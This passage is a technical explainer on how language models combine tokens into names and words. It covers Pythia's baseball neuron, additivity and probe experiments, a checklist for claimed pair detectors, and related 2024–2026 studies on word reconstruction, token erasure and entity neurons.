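It responds to more than baseball. In news text, it fired in baseball-like contexts and sometimes for other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

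### Do early layers scramble the name?

A purely additive layer gives the same total for two real names as for the two names made by swapping their surnames. Google DeepMind's team turned this into a score for how far a layer departs from addition. Write f for the layer's output, and let U and V be two unrelated, unfamiliar names:

score = ‖f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) − f(Michael Duncan) − f(Tim Jordan)‖ / ‖f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) − f(U) − f(V)‖

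The score is 0 for an additive layer and about 1 if the swapped names are no more similar to the real ones than arbitrary names are. A hand-built layer with a separate neuron for each real name scores exactly 1, because all the unfamiliar names give zero.

Most of the five layers scored 60% to 70%, with layer 2 a little lower. Any non-linear layer breaks additive structure to some extent, so the team also tested the layers with shuffled weights and biases for comparison. The shuffled layers scored 20% to 40%, so training made the layers break this structure more than would be expected by chance. The residual stream, which still carries the original sum, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

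Starting from two unfamiliar names instead of two athletes made no significant difference. This result fits a general scrambling step better than a table of detectors for known names, which would not activate on unfamiliar ones. But it does not show that later layers look up the scrambled code.

The other two tests gave evidence against strict hashing. The team trained linear probes to read the sport from the residual stream after each layer. They used 80% of the names for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this with ten different splits. The sum of the tokens already gave about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, because some names are informative on their own. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly through the layers. It increased markedly between layers 4 and 5, partly because of the baseball neuron, but the sport did not suddenly become readable there.

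Familiar names also produced larger feed-forward outputs than unfamiliar ones. The difference appeared even in layer 1, which the cut-down model does not need. That layer seems to help later heads distinguish athletes' names from other names. Early layers therefore contain knowledge about particular names, contrary to the strict hypothesis.

The remaining hypothesis is a mixture in which early layers scramble the name and also write some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen and extend. The evidence broadly supports this hypothesis, but the team found it extremely hard to falsify because almost any gradual improvement across layers is compatible with it.

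This is why they consider the ambitious version of their goal mostly a failure. They found the layers that turn names into sports, ruled out a simple explanation of how those layers work, and identified one useful neuron, but they could not explain from the weights how the model stores the fact that Tim Duncan plays basketball.

### A result that only looked decisive

Another experiment initially seemed to support lookup. If the baseball neuron looks up individual players, it should respond to information that is unique to each one. The team took each athlete's vector in the residual stream and removed the part in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. With about 1,500 athletes and 2,560 dimensions, this removed about 60% of the dimensions. The neuron still separated baseball players from the other athletes with an AUC of about 60%. The shared information seemed to be gone, so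 the neuron had apparently responded to the players individually.

The projection may not remove all shared information. Suppose every baseball player's vector is the same "plays baseball" direction plus random noise ten times as long, and 500 of the 1,500 athletes play baseball. Even the average of those 500 vectors contains noise almost half as long as the shared part. No combination of them reproduces the shared direction exactly, so removing all these combinations still leaves about a quarter of the shared direction's original length. A neuron that responds to this direction would still score well above 50%, although the vectors contain no facts about individual players.

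A result above chance was therefore likely under both explanations. Running the same projection on made-up vectors containing only a shared direction and noise would have shown this beforehand.

### Checking a claimed pair detector

These experiments suggest four checks for any claim that a neuron, or a group of neurons, detects a token pair.

1. Compare the pair with crossed pairs. For "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan", measure the response to "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" as well, and to each token with many unrelated partners. Repeat the test with shuffled weights, because an untrained non-linear layer also treats crossed pairs differently.
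2. Use names that played no part in finding the detector. For a neuron that claims to represent a sport, compare its accuracy on these names with what the separate tokens reveal, which was 50% in Pythia and not 33%. For a detector of one particular name, include unfamiliar names to see whether it stays off.
3. Ablate the detector and measure the loss on its pair and on control pairs. Replace the activation with its average over similar names, not only with zero. For the baseball neuron, zero increased the loss more than three times as much as the average did, probably because zero is an unusual value for that neuron.
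4. Predict the response from the weights before measuring it. Near the start of the model, the dot products of the input weights with the two token vectors give the expected pre-activation for the pair and for each half-match. If the real response to the pair is much larger than predicted, an earlier layer has probably detected the pair already. The output weights should likewise predict which answer changes under ablation.

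The baseball neuron passes the third check for baseball players as a group, and its output weights correctly predict its effect. But researchers have not found a rule in its input weights that determines which players activate it. The last check is the most demanding because it requires an explanation of the mechanism as well as evidence that the neuron matters.

### Joining pieces of words

A model also has to combine tokens when its tokeniser splits a word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are normally a single token and gave them to Llama2-7B in pieces, splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts", for example. They compared the residual stream at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. In the best layer, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time.

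They also tested crossed pairs on a large scale by swapping pieces between real words to make nonwords. Each piece kept its usual position, so "ing" stayed at the end. A simple classifier applied to the residual stream at the last piece distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy. At the piece before it, accuracy was only 61%, so the difference appears mostly once the word is complete.

To test the role of feed-forward layers, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" before their suffix. They then removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, which appeared in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little effect. The test is partly circular because they chose the outputs for resembling the word and then measured whether the residual stream still resembled it.

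A second test avoids the circularity by measuring whether the model answers a question correctly. When the researchers split country names in two and asked for the capital, the model was right 88% of the time. Removing random feed-forward outputs reduced this to 74%, and removing those that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model evidently uses the joined representation. However, about 23% of words that naturally have several tokens did not become readable as whole words at any layer, at least with the method used.

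Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another sign that models combine tokens. They trained linear probes on ordinary text to identify the current and previous tokens from the residual stream of two Llama models. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a known name or a multi-token word, but not at other tokens. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, either word may be hard to identify from the stream.

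This is consistent with the OPT neurons whose output weights oppose the tokens they detect, and also with scrambling, because a linear probe can fail when the information is still present in another form. Erasure was a poor way to list the names a model knows. Feucht and colleagues recovered about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 45% were multi-token words or names, but the method missed more than 98% of such words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were multi-token words or names.

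### Separating attention from the feed-forward layer

Probes and ablations in 2024 did not establish which part of the model combines the tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the components' contributions using pairs of split words that share one token. In each pair, Llama2-7B reconstructs one word well and the other badly. The researchers copied a component's output from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

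| Shared piece | Example | Copying layer 1's attention output | Copying layer 1's feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | 53% of the gap closed | Less than 53% |
| First | "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | 1% | 53% |

When two pairs share the last piece, any difference between the runs must come from the first piece, which attention brings in. When they share the first piece, attention delivers nearly the same vector in both runs, and the difference comes from how the feed-forward layer responds to that vector and the last piece. This supports the hand-built account, in which attention brings in the first piece and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last.

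Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested. Models whose attention uses rotary position encoding, which gives heads direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten layers. The researchers suggest that direct access to distance makes it easier for an early head to attend exactly one token back, but they have not tested this.

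They also multiplied the feed-forward output by factors from 0 to 4. The match with the whole word improved smoothly up to the normal strength, then declined smoothly. They conclude that the layer does not retrieve words from discrete key-value entries. This inference seems too strong. Scaling the output of a hand-built pair detector would also have a smooth effect, because the scaling happens after the neuron applies its threshold. Testing for a threshold would require varying the layer's input and recording individual neurons.

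All these words also have a single-token form, which the experiment needs for comparison. The experiment does not test whether names like "Michael Jordan" work the same way.

### Single neurons for famous names

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, return to names and report much more localised neurons than *Fact Finding* did. They took 200 well-known people and places and gave seven models various prompts about each. For every neuron, they standardised its activation at the last token of the name and calculated

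stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

The highest-scoring neuron became the candidate "entity cell" for that name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six layers.

Yona and colleagues then multiplied each candidate's activation by a negative number, a stronger intervention than ablation. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this kind of test.

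They also tried to supply an entity that the prompt did not mention. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and switched on a single cell for the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the top five next tokens 63.3% of the time. The rate was only 1.8% when they switched on no cell or another entity's cell.

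These results weaken any general claim that models spread each name over many neurons. They do not establish that one neuron supplies all of a model's information about a person, because the tests used only two questions per entity. The researchers also chose the injection strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look stronger than it is. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models.

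The Obama cell also responded to most misspellings and variants of his name, and other cells responded to acronyms or to names in several languages. Such a cell does more than compute the AND of two particular tokens. It may combine many alternative spellings, or it may read a representation that earlier layers have already joined. Comparing its pre-activation with the value predicted from the raw tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

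*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on another model, Phi-2, that removed one attention or feed-forward block at a time. Apart from blocks in the first layer, removing any single block had no noticeable effect on the final representation of a name. This may mean that the work of combining tokens is spread across blocks, or that the remaining blocks compensate for a missing one.

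A layer can also combine two tokens without storing any facts about the pair. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes small models that take a subject and a relation and output the matching attribute. The researchers froze a trained feed-forward layer, replaced all the facts with random new ones and wrote these into the subject embeddings. The frozen layer still achieved substantial accuracy on the new facts. It had learned to select the requested attribute from whatever the embedding contained.

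This cannot by itself explain how a model recognises "Michael Jordan", because the embedding of "Jordan" is the same for everyone with that name. It could apply once early layers have formed a vector for the person and a later part of the model selects his sport or team. A neuron in that later part might respond strongly to a particular name and relation together, and pass an ablation test, even though the fact is in the vector it reads.
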